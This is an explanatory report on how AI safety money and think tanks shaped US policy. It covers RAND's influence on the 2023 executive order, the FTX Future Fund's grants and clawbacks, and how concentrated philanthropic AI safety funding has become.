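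DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which relied on Politico, went further than Cruz's summary and reported that RAND had helped draft the final documents. "Substantial drafts" and "initial recommendations" could describe the same papers, since a long early draft would fit both phrases. Neither Cruz nor DailyAI quoted any of what RAND sent, so nobody can yet tell how much of it reached the final order. White House records generally open to public requests five years after a president leaves office, which for Biden means January 2030.

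### What Section 4 required of developers

Most of Section 4 consisted of instructions to federal agencies to write guidelines, build testing tools or study risks. The duties on companies were in Section 4.2. Biden relied there on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. Each company had to report:

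- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, these had to include any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found exploitable software flaws or could copy itself.

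Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

The interim thresholds covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and any cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take about twelve days to reach the general model threshold. Alstott had told the Senate that 10²⁶ operations was several times more than any AI system had yet used, so the general threshold probably covered no existing model at the signing.

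These were duties to report. Section 4 gave no official the power to stop a training run or block a release.

### Are all six of Alstott's recommendations in the order?

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. Anyone can check that, because both texts are public.

| Alstott's recommendation, September 2023 | Section 4 of the order, October 2023 |
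|---|---|
| 1. Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second. Commerce is to propose identity checks and reports, but only for foreign customers. No duty to secure the cluster |
| 2. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must protect them from theft and leaks | The same threshold. Developers report what protection they have |
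| 3. Independent assessors review these models before training, during it and before release; the government could hold back unsafe ones | Developers report their own test results. No independent review and no power to hold a model back |
| 4. A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No equivalent |
| 5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must know their customers | A framework encourages providers to screen customers |
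| 6. Providers must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | The same framework encourages screening of sequences, with no set length. Agencies that fund life-science research must make buying from compliant suppliers a condition of funding |

Section 4 of the order covers five of the six subjects, but the order adopts none of the six recommendations in full. It omits the safe harbour. The closest provision is an advisory board on AI safety and security at the Department of Homeland Security, which was to advise on incident response, among other matters. Cruz would have been right to say that the order covers most of the same subjects.

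The biggest gap is in the third row. Alstott compared his independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the agency must be satisfied before a launch can go ahead. This amounts to licensing, and it was central to what he had been circulating since April. The order contains nothing like it, perhaps because a president would have struggled to create a licensing system without an act of Congress.

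Alstott's proposals and the order may set different thresholds even where they cover the same subject. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023, perform roughly 10¹⁹ operations a second, so Alstott's cluster rule would have applied to installations a tenth to a fifth of the minimum size the order covered.

The 10²⁶ figure is the most specific detail the texts share, and it is the best textual evidence that RAND's advice made it into the order. It isn't conclusive, because several people could have independently chosen a round power of ten just above the largest existing models. The overlap also doesn't show the direction of influence. If RAND was already sending drafts to the White House in September, Alstott may have been describing to senators a threshold that he knew officials were considering.

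The order addresses present-day harms, so the critics' fear that catastrophic risk would crowd them out did not come true here, whatever happened in Congress. Section 4 itself covers labelling AI-generated content and preventing AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Later sections deal with workers, civil rights and privacy.

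### What else Cruz got wrong

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, so Cruz was wrong to call it "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. The only grant Politico mentioned between it and either company was the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 for safety work. Cruz could have made his point accurately by citing real ties, such as Matheny's seat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

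He also wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", which ignores the thresholds. He presented Section 4 as a plan to control what Americans can see and share. Its content provisions ask the Commerce Department to study and advise on labelling and detection, and the White House budget office to issue guidance on labelling the government's own material, but they give nobody the power to take anything down.

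His questions were more useful than his accusations, because a full answer would settle most of what remains in dispute. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in drafting the order and to identify everyone there who had advised the government on it, along with everyone whom another organisation had paid for work at RAND since January 2021.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, a day before Politico published its story on RAND and the order, three Democratic and three Republican leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would pay outside researchers. The members wanted to know how it would choose them.

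Much of the letter is about the quality of the research. In extracts published in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023), the members complain that findings in AI safety are "often self-referential" and have not been improved by answering expert critics. They added that people in the field disagree about its scope and definitions, and that sound tests of AI trustworthiness could take years to develop. They asked NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and objected to making awards without open competition. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* lists the grants they hoped to prevent, such as research that companies keep secret and evaluations that don't measure what they are supposed to.

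The members mention RAND only in a footnote, and neither Foushee's press release nor Nextgov's article mentions it. Two weeks later, DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) made RAND the subject of its headline. Politico's story was out by then and the connection must have seemed obvious, but the members had signed the letter before that story appeared. The headline also attributes the concern to Congress, although it came from six members of one House committee. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, read the letter more carefully. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the members on how contested the science is.

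DailyAI's version is also less damaging to AI safety researchers. A conflict of interest at RAND would be one institution's problem, and disclosure would partly fix it. If the members were right about weak review, the results would be unreliable even if every funder were disclosed. If the committee's Horizon fellow was supposed to make the committee friendlier to the field, the fellow had not done so by December.

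### How RAND, CSET and CNAS answered

Hiday told Bordelon that the 2023 gifts did not affect RAND's recommendations, because "strict guidelines" prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. He rejected the idea that work on long-term risks distracts lawmakers from immediate harms, and said that analysts can and should discuss both. RAND's case is reasonable, because discretionary gifts give the donor no say over a particular study, and RAND had other substantial income from the four research centres it runs for the federal government.

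But the safeguards apply mainly to research publications. A note in Alstott's testimony describes RAND's demanding quality checks and its practice of disclosing who funded its published research, then adds that the testimony "is not a research publication". According to another note, the opinions in it are his alone. The written statement does not mention Open Philanthropy. By Alstott's own description, the April licensing plan was not a RAND report either, and drafts for the White House would presumably not count as one. So he could follow every rule Hiday had in mind while the senators, the congressional staff and perhaps the officials learned nothing about the donor from the documents they received.

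CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more heavily. It received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, nearly all its funding at that stage. Tessa Baker, its spokesperson, said that Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor but that CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. She pointed out that some CSET researchers concentrate on harms that AI already causes. Readers can easily confirm this from CSET's publications, so it is better evidence of independence than a promise, but a centre can publish varied research and still be careful about a subject its main donor cares about.

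The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, received several smaller grants. One, in 2020, was for the researcher Paul Scharre, who has since argued for licensing advanced AI. A CNAS spokesperson, Alexa Whaley, replied that CNAS takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources for purposes that fit its mission. The lack of institutional positions is beside the point, because the grant was for one person's work and he can hold positions even if CNAS does not. CNAS publishes a list of its donors every year, according to a notice in a report on AI preparedness by CNAS (2025), so readers can at least look the donor up.

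The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on documents the newspaper obtained, which show that Matheny, while working at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help with AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan went on to play a leading part in the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China.

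The reimbursement matters because it means taxpayers paid Buchanan while he was in government, whereas donors pay a Horizon fellow's salary throughout. The Examiner conceded that the ties do not show that anyone at CSET or its donors dictated his views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had complied with every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

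Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the White House on technology and national security, which may be another reason it turned to RAND in 2023. Officials drafting an order on that subject would naturally call former colleagues. The gifts did not buy that access, but by paying for researchers and fellows, they may have given RAND people to spare when the White House wanted help at short notice.

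### After the order

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code, ending its reporting duties after less than fifteen months. In 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409 on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in Biden's, and describes its oversight of advanced models as voluntary, with no requirement for licences or approval before release. Trump had no obligation to Biden's advisers, so his return to part of the same agenda suggests that support for it does not depend on RAND's donors. Neither order adopted the licensing proposed in the April 2023 plan.

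The AI Safety Institute outlived the order too. Foushee's press release credits the order with creating the institute, but Section 4 of the order does not mention it, and NIST describes it as established "following" the order. ANSI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) dates its launch to November 2023 and describes two agreements that let it examine each company's major new models before and after release. These voluntary agreements gave the government something close to the early look at models that Alstott had wanted, but no power to block a release. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

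RAND has kept advising Congress. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI surpassing human abilities might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", for instance in cyberspace (The Washington Times, 2025). That autumn RAND published one report on technical options for countering a rogue AI and another on securing the most advanced models, according to the publications list in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation*.

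The gifts have continued. Open Philanthropy lists a further $5 million to be spent at Matheny's discretion and $6 million that he assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025, part of it for a new centre on China. Jaan Tallinn gave the Technology and Security Policy Center about $1 million that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

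In September 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years for Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces the grant notice. The grant brings the Open Philanthropy gifts described here to about $56 million. Canary resembles the third recommendation in Alstott's testimony, which was independent testing of powerful models, but a donor pays for it and developers don't have to wait for the results.

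## What happened to the FTX money in AI safety?

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. Press reports after its collapse credited Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange with more than $530 million for AI organisations. About $500 million of that bought shares in Anthropic, and about $30 million went to grants. Only a small part of the money whose purpose was published went to policy work.

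### The Future Fund's grants

The FTX Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022 and planned to spend at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion if its staff found enough good projects. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) describes the fund's purpose as improving humanity's long-term prospects, and lists safe AI development and preventing biological catastrophe among its interests. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money. His colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also gave large sums, and all three later pleaded guilty to fraud.

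Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. When a reader of the announcement asked what the fund would add to Open Philanthropy, Beckstead replied in a comment that its work was "highly continuous with Open Phil's work". So the field gained a second rich donor with much the same funding priorities.

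The fund's main experiment was regranting, letting outsiders give away a donor's money. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) invited part-time grantmakers to find projects that the staff would miss. Each had a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked their recommendations for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours, before paying. Regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict, and they earned more for making more and better grants. The fund kept their names private, so outsiders couldn't tell who had chosen a recipient or how the two knew each other.

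The speed had benefits. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and got him a grant within 24 hours, in time for him to choose biosecurity over a law firm.

By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. Regrantors accounted for 168 of them, worth $31 million. Another $26 million went to 69 of the 1,700 people and groups who had answered an open call. The fund's small staff chose the other 25, which were worth $73 million, more than half the total.

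The fund's June update shows 76 AI grants worth $20 million, along with $34 million for projects to build up effective altruism and $30 million for biological risk. Later reports put its AI safety money at about $30 million. Both AI figures can be right, because the fund kept making grants after June. In mid-November, *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) put the fund's total pledges at $160 million.

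Beckstead and colleagues did not split the AI money between policy and technical work. They did describe some of the grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | A research assistant built on a language model |
| Cornell University | $1.5 million | Mathematical theory of alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1 million | A researcher and an assistant on AI policy and skilled immigration, for three years |
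| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | A summer course for up to 100 students |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | A repeat of a survey of AI experts |
| Prizes at two research conferences | $80,000 | Finding hidden behaviour in neural networks, and making them harder to fool |
| Two individual researchers | About $80,000 | Salary, computing and research |

These grants add up to $8.4 million. The only policy grant went to the Federation of American Scientists and was partly about immigration, so at most 12 percent of the money went to policy. The list is not a random sample, because the staff picked grants they found interesting or representative, and it leaves out more than half of the AI money. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the Future Fund was mainly a lobbying operation.

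The timing also limited the money's influence in Washington. FTX failed 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most congressional activity on AI came after the release. Bankman-Fried's money could affect the 2023 debate only through people and groups it had already helped establish. The $530 million does not include his political contributions.

### The collapse

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the FTX Future Fund's team resigned at almost the same time. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many grants it had promised.

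According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some university researchers never got the FTX money they were counting on, and others tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to. At least 20 researchers at top universities had received more than $100,000 each. The FTX fund had never disclosed the size of its endowment, so researchers could not judge whether it could keep paying. Good Ventures' grantees face less of this risk because the money for their future grants is already in the foundation.

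Kahn feared lasting damage to AI safety. He thought the field could lose much of its funding, and that students put off by the scandal around effective altruism might avoid it. The funding loss he feared did not happen. Open Philanthropy's AI safety commitments for 2024 alone were more than five times what FTX had granted, though this also made the field more dependent on one couple. The effect on students is harder to judge, because there is no record of those who decided against the field. The sudden end of FTX's grants clearly hurt people who had left jobs or hired staff because they had been promised money.

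A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. The judges wrote that he had used FTX as his "own personal piggy bank" and had spent customers' money on property, political contributions and investments. The Associated Press report *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026) puts customers' losses at about $8 billion.

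### Taking apart the $530 million

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article DeepLearning.AI published a month after the bankruptcy, reports that FTX had "given or promised" more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, a figure from The New York Times. According to the article, Anthropic received $500 million, and the Future Fund had set aside $30 million for AI safety. Anthropic's share was therefore about 94 percent, and the other organisations averaged less than half a million dollars each, some of it perhaps only promised.

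Unchained reported that Bankman-Fried bought about 8 percent of Anthropic in 2021 through an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay. The money did not come from the Future Fund, which did not yet exist.

A donor gets no money back from a grant, however well the grantee does, but can influence the grantee through the prospect of another grant. A shareholder can't threaten to stop paying, because the company already has the money, but gains if the company grows and loses if a new law damages it. Someone who suspected Bankman-Fried of using the $30 million in grants to shape research would look for grantees who avoided conclusions he disliked. Someone suspicious of the $500 million investment in Anthropic would look for him pressing for rules that helped the company against its rivals. Adding the two sums hides this difference and makes the grants look almost eighteen times larger than they were.

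The shares rose in value, which benefited the people FTX had cheated. In March 2024 the managers who had taken over the bankrupt company (its "estate") agreed to sell about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, to buyers including Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity. They later sold the remaining 15 million shares at $30 each for $452 million, Bitcoinist reported. The two sales brought in about $1.3 billion for shares that had cost $500 million. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, the judge said he deserved no credit for money that customers and investors might get back.

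### How an estate takes back a gift

A bankrupt company owes more than it has, and the law tries to share what is left fairly among its creditors. If the company gave money away or paid favoured creditors shortly before it failed, less remains for the others. Clawback claims let the estate recover some of that money.

A *preference claim* covers debts that the company paid in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, which for FTX means from mid-August 2022. A supplier paid in full in October did better than one still waiting in November, so the estate can ask for the money back and share it among creditors, even if nobody did anything wrong. The rule is hard to apply to grants because a gift is not usually a debt, though an instalment due under a signed grant agreement might count as one.

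A *fraudulent transfer claim* can cover payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy, and state law can extend that period. The estate can win by showing that the company moved money to keep it from creditors. It can also win without proving bad intent if the company was insolvent and got much less than fair value in return. The word "fraudulent" describes the payment, so an honest recipient may still have to return the money. Charities are exposed because a donor gets nothing in return that it could sell. A grantee's lawyer might argue that the grant improved FTX's reputation, but the estate can't use that to repay creditors.

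The FTX Foundation, the nonprofit behind many of the grants, was not among the companies that filed for bankruptcy. This gave its grantees an extra argument against returning the money but did not fully protect them, because the bankruptcy estate can sometimes pursue later recipients of money that passed through an intermediary. Someone who took the money in good faith and gave fair value for it, such as an employee who worked for a salary, is much safer.

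Anthropic was in a far better position than the grantees, which shared the other 6 percent of the money and had to worry about lawyers' letters. Anthropic had given FTX shares in exchange for the $500 million. Those shares were worth more than FTX had paid, so the estate could sell them and Anthropic kept the money.

### Three recipients

The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million, more than any single AI grant in the June update. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the center for information about the payments, a step short of a lawsuit. Nover, in *Hard Numbers*, described the request as part of a wider effort to recover as much as possible for customers, lenders and investors.

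FTX's funding of the Center for AI Safety is the clearest link between FTX and later advocacy. The money may have helped the center grow large enough to organise its 2023 extinction statement and start lobbying. But by the time the statement came out, Bankman-Fried was facing trial and could no longer influence the center by giving or withholding money.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, had received a $1.25 million grant. Soon after the collapse, without waiting for the estate to make a claim, it said it would return the grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Unlike a small group with other funding, a graduate student who has already spent a stipend on rent can't afford to do this.

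In December 2023 Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced that it had agreed to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. According to Fortune (2022), the Future Fund had given $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, and both had ties to the fund's leaders. Settlements are often for less than the sum claimed, so full repayment suggests that the charity had a weak defence or badly wanted to end the dispute. Commercial defendants could get better terms. Early in 2024 the estate agreed to drop a suit for at least $323.5 million over FTX's purchase of a European business, ABI reported.

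Bankruptcy law gives an estate two years from the filing to bring clawback claims, so the FTX estate's deadline was in November 2024. A demand letter does not extend it. After the deadline, the estate could pursue a US clawback only against recipients it had already sued or who had agreed to an extension. If the Center for AI Safety was in neither group, it could keep whatever it had left. Recipients outside the United States may face claims for longer, since some countries have longer time limits (New Zealand's is six years).

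Before the deadline, a careful grantee had good reason to leave unspent money in the bank, where it paid for no research. After the deadline, whether to keep or return a grant was mostly an ethical question, and by then the estate needed the money much less. Recovering all of FTX's AI safety grants would have added only about 2 percent to what the estate made from Anthropic.

### Who could have known?

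DeepLearning.AI concluded that organisations seeking money must vet their donors carefully. That is good advice, but it doesn't show what an ordinary grantee could have found. Some recipients made routine checks. In comments under *Announcing the Future Fund*, people at three University of California campuses asked for basic facts about the foundation. An applicant from Berkeley needed its full name, address and charitable status. A research office at Santa Cruz wanted details for its list of sponsors, and other users downvoted the question. State tax law and university policy required Irvine to confirm that the foundation was a registered charity, which it couldn't do. Without proof, Irvine would still apply but would have to charge its full rate for overheads.

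Those checks would not have uncovered the fraud even if FTX had answered every question promptly, because a tax certificate doesn't show whether an exchange has lent its customers' deposits to its owner's trading firm. Professional investors, who had far more access and more at stake, also missed it and lost $1.7 billion, so it is hard to blame a mathematics department for doing the same.

The fund's leaders and other senior people in effective altruism had more information. In a comment under the resignation letter, Kerry Vaughan wrote that friends of his had left Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, as a group during its first year. He said they objected to extreme risks and to the firm's failure to keep investors' money separate from its own. He believed that leaders of the movement, including some at the fund, knew about this, but he did not claim that any of them knew of a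 fraud.

Two former employees answered him. One thought the summary was inaccurate, particularly about how the departures had happened. The other thought that part was overstated but broadly right, and recalled "a flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards". The second employee also admitted seeing no warning signs at a first meeting and making excuses for Bankman-Fried in the early weeks. All of this appeared just after the collapse, when it was easy to remember having doubts. But the accounts agree that a group of early colleagues left in 2018, and anyone considering building a large charitable fund on Bankman-Fried's money could have contacted some of them.

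The fund's staff vetted regrantors' proposals for harm and conflicts of interest, but they did not examine the donor's finances. An outside audit might have found the fraud. If FTX had been required to pay a year's grants in advance into an account it did not control, researchers would not have had to rely on promises, though the FTX estate could still have tried to recover the money.

### Does the fraud discredit the research?

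For most of the technical work, it makes no difference that the money came from FTX. Cornell's grant paid for mathematics, and another mathematician can check a proof without knowing who funded it. A survey depends more on trust, because readers rely on the people who ran it to choose the sample and word the questions fairly. But the AI Impacts survey repeated one from 2016, three years before Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX, so anyone who thinks his money skewed the answers can compare the two.

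Kahn reported a more serious worry, that Bankman-Fried had used the movement's own reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, to excuse his conduct. MacAskill replied that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles" of effective altruism. The more critical of the two former employees thought Bankman-Fried did believe the ends justified the means, but this employee did not blame the movement for it. If the critics are right, people have a reason to distrust effective altruists' ethics, and perhaps to avoid letting them manage other people's money. That would still be very little evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

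Some people may have taken a Future Fund grant as a sign that a project was good. The fraud is a reason to trust that sign a little less, because the staff who chose the grants had badly misjudged their own donor, though judging a financier and judging a research proposal are different skills.

A project's merits can be judged without relying on the FTX Future Fund's endorsement. The fund gave $1.2 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity group working on universal screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A year later, Biden's executive order on AI encouraged the same kind of screening. Whether screening catches dangerous orders depends on the software and on how many suppliers use it.

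## How concentrated is the funding, and what can a dominant donor do to a field?

Coefficient Giving, which mostly spends Moskovitz and Tuna's money, made about 72 percent of the AI safety grants that outsiders could count for 2025. No other funder made more than 11 percent. In 2026 Coefficient's share will probably fall to a little over half, partly because a foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI has started giving. Even without telling grantees what to write, a funder of that size can decide which projects exist and who earns a living working on the subject.

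### Each funder's share

The best public breakdown of the funding is in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. For the 1 November 2026 edition, its compiler used grant databases where funders publish them, and otherwise relied on job advertisements, staff posts and private messages. Many of the figures are best guesses.

| Funder | What it is | 2025, $m | Share | 2026 (expected), $m | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
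| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish pooled fund | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's fund, which Moskovitz joined in 2026 | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
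| Lightcone Commons | Pooled fund launched in 2026 | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | Small grants, mostly to individuals and new groups | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
| **Total** | | **566** | | **1,852** | |

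The figures in the 2026 column are uncertain. In the August edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the compiler expected $350 million from Longview, but by November the estimate was $200 million. Some money is also counted twice because a few of these funders give to each other.

The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research and what governments spend through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Including that spending would shrink Coefficient's share of all safety funding, perhaps by a lot. But a company's safety team won't lobby for a law its employer opposes, so neither source does much for an advocacy group looking for a grant. Including Coefficient's unlisted grants would raise its share. Its $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026, is not in its public database.

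### Measuring concentration

Competition regulators measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000. A market with two equal firms scores 5,000, and one with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

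With donors in place of firms, the calculation for 2025 is:

72.2² + 10.6² + 6.2² + 5.3² + 2.6² + 1.8² + 1.1² + 0.2² ≈ 5,400

That is three times the threshold, and about what the index would be if two donors of slightly unequal size supplied all the funding. About $85 million of Coefficient's 2025 figure comes from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and some of it may be unrelated to AI. Excluding that fund, the index is still about 4,800.

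The expected figures for 2026 give an index of about 3,300, roughly what three equal donors would produce. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about two-fifths of the drop in the index, which would be about 4,200 without it. The index also depends on whether one counts the organisations that choose grants or the people who fund them. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone Commons. If his money is attributed to him regardless of who chooses the grants, the index rises to about 3,500.

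The merger threshold is only a rough guide here, because regulators worry mainly about sellers who can raise prices, and donors are more like buyers. A grantee who falls out with the largest donor can't easily get the same work funded elsewhere.

### What a dominant donor can do

A donor can change a field by paying people who already agree with the donor, even if nobody changes their mind. Most AI safety money is closed to unsolicited applicants. The compiler marks only six of the funders in the table as taking general applications, and those six account for about 8 percent of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research, so its staff's contacts matter a great deal.

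Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team replied to such complaints in *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work, including some who doubt that AI poses catastrophic risks at all. His reply answers the charge that Open Philanthropy demands agreement, but it doesn't show what share of the money goes to dissenters, which one would need to know to judge how strongly the funding favors people who agree.

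The best-documented example is political. lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said this mattered little in practice, because his team recommended such work to other donors and had found few good opportunities in years of looking. Another forum user thought the largest donor's reluctance discouraged people from founding right-of-centre groups. If so, the donor is partly responsible for the shortage of opportunities. Neither proposed a way to check this, but another large donor could test it by advertising funding for such groups and seeing who applied.

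Applicants can also shape their proposals to fit a dominant funder's priorities. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start new AI safety organisations. It lists initiatives Coefficient wants to fund and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, so founders have good reason to read the list before deciding what to propose. This may do good, since a grantmaker who sees hundreds of projects can spot a gap that one researcher can't. But it can also lead founders to drop ideas that aren't on the list. Funders' published grants don't show which ideas were dropped, so the evidence for this effect is mostly common sense about incentives.

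Criticism that people withhold also leaves little record. The forum user who raised the political point also guessed that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could hurt a group's chances of a grant, and that criticising Open Philanthropy would hurt them much less. lukeprog posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising AI companies, but withdrew two because the journalists were not grantees. The remaining examples show that the money doesn't stop people from attacking the industry, but the forum user was worried about criticism of the donors themselves.

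Funders sometimes act on what people say in public. On 3 October 2026 Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The *AI safety funder bulletin* doesn't reproduce the statements, and nothing in its account suggests that they were about donors. A funder is entitled to refuse money to someone whose views it finds repugnant, but other applicants will have noticed, and they can't know exactly which statements would lose them a grant.

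Dependence on one donor is easier to measure. Many people on all sides of the AI debate use data on AI progress from Epoch AI, a research institute that lists its donors and the amounts they gave on its *Support Us* page. Coefficient gave it about $34.6 million between March 2025 and October 2026, including a single general support grant of $22.7 million in the final month. If Coefficient did not renew that grant, few other funders in the table could replace it without giving up most of what they now fund.

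Some groups reduce the risk of depending on one donor by raising money from several. FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and a fund backed by AI companies. These funders are a little less independent of one another than they look, because Open Philanthropy has long been CSET's largest donor.

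Finally, if one office chooses most of the grants, its mistakes affect most of the field. Coefficient has 43 people on AI-focused grant teams, so its choices don't reflect one person's taste, but the staff share a method and answer to the same two donors. The smaller funders don't always provide an independent judgment. The head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, as does Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender for Tallinn's fund. The founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on Schmidt Sciences' advisory board for AI safety. People who move between funders bring useful knowledge, but also the same opinions about whose work is good.

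Tallinn's fund tries to guard against this by having people other than the donor judge applications. In 2026 it had twelve part-time recommenders in three groups with different priorities, the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. They clearly had some freedom, because the Freedom Track ended up with $31 million after the fund had estimated $2 million to $4 million. But the chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted that some applications its evaluators had recommended never went forward, and that the confusion had caused a backlash among evaluators. Even so, Moskovitz gave 46 percent of the main round's money through this process, which his own grantmaker doesn't run, and that is better evidence of openness than any statement about welcoming disagreement.

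### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) group that lobbied Congress to require safety audits of advanced AI and to create a government office that could block a model's release. Four volunteers started it in June 2023, and it had ten staff by January 2025. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted 406 meetings with congressional offices. He also said that three offices, which he wouldn't name, had accepted the center's edits to draft bills, but none of the bills passed.

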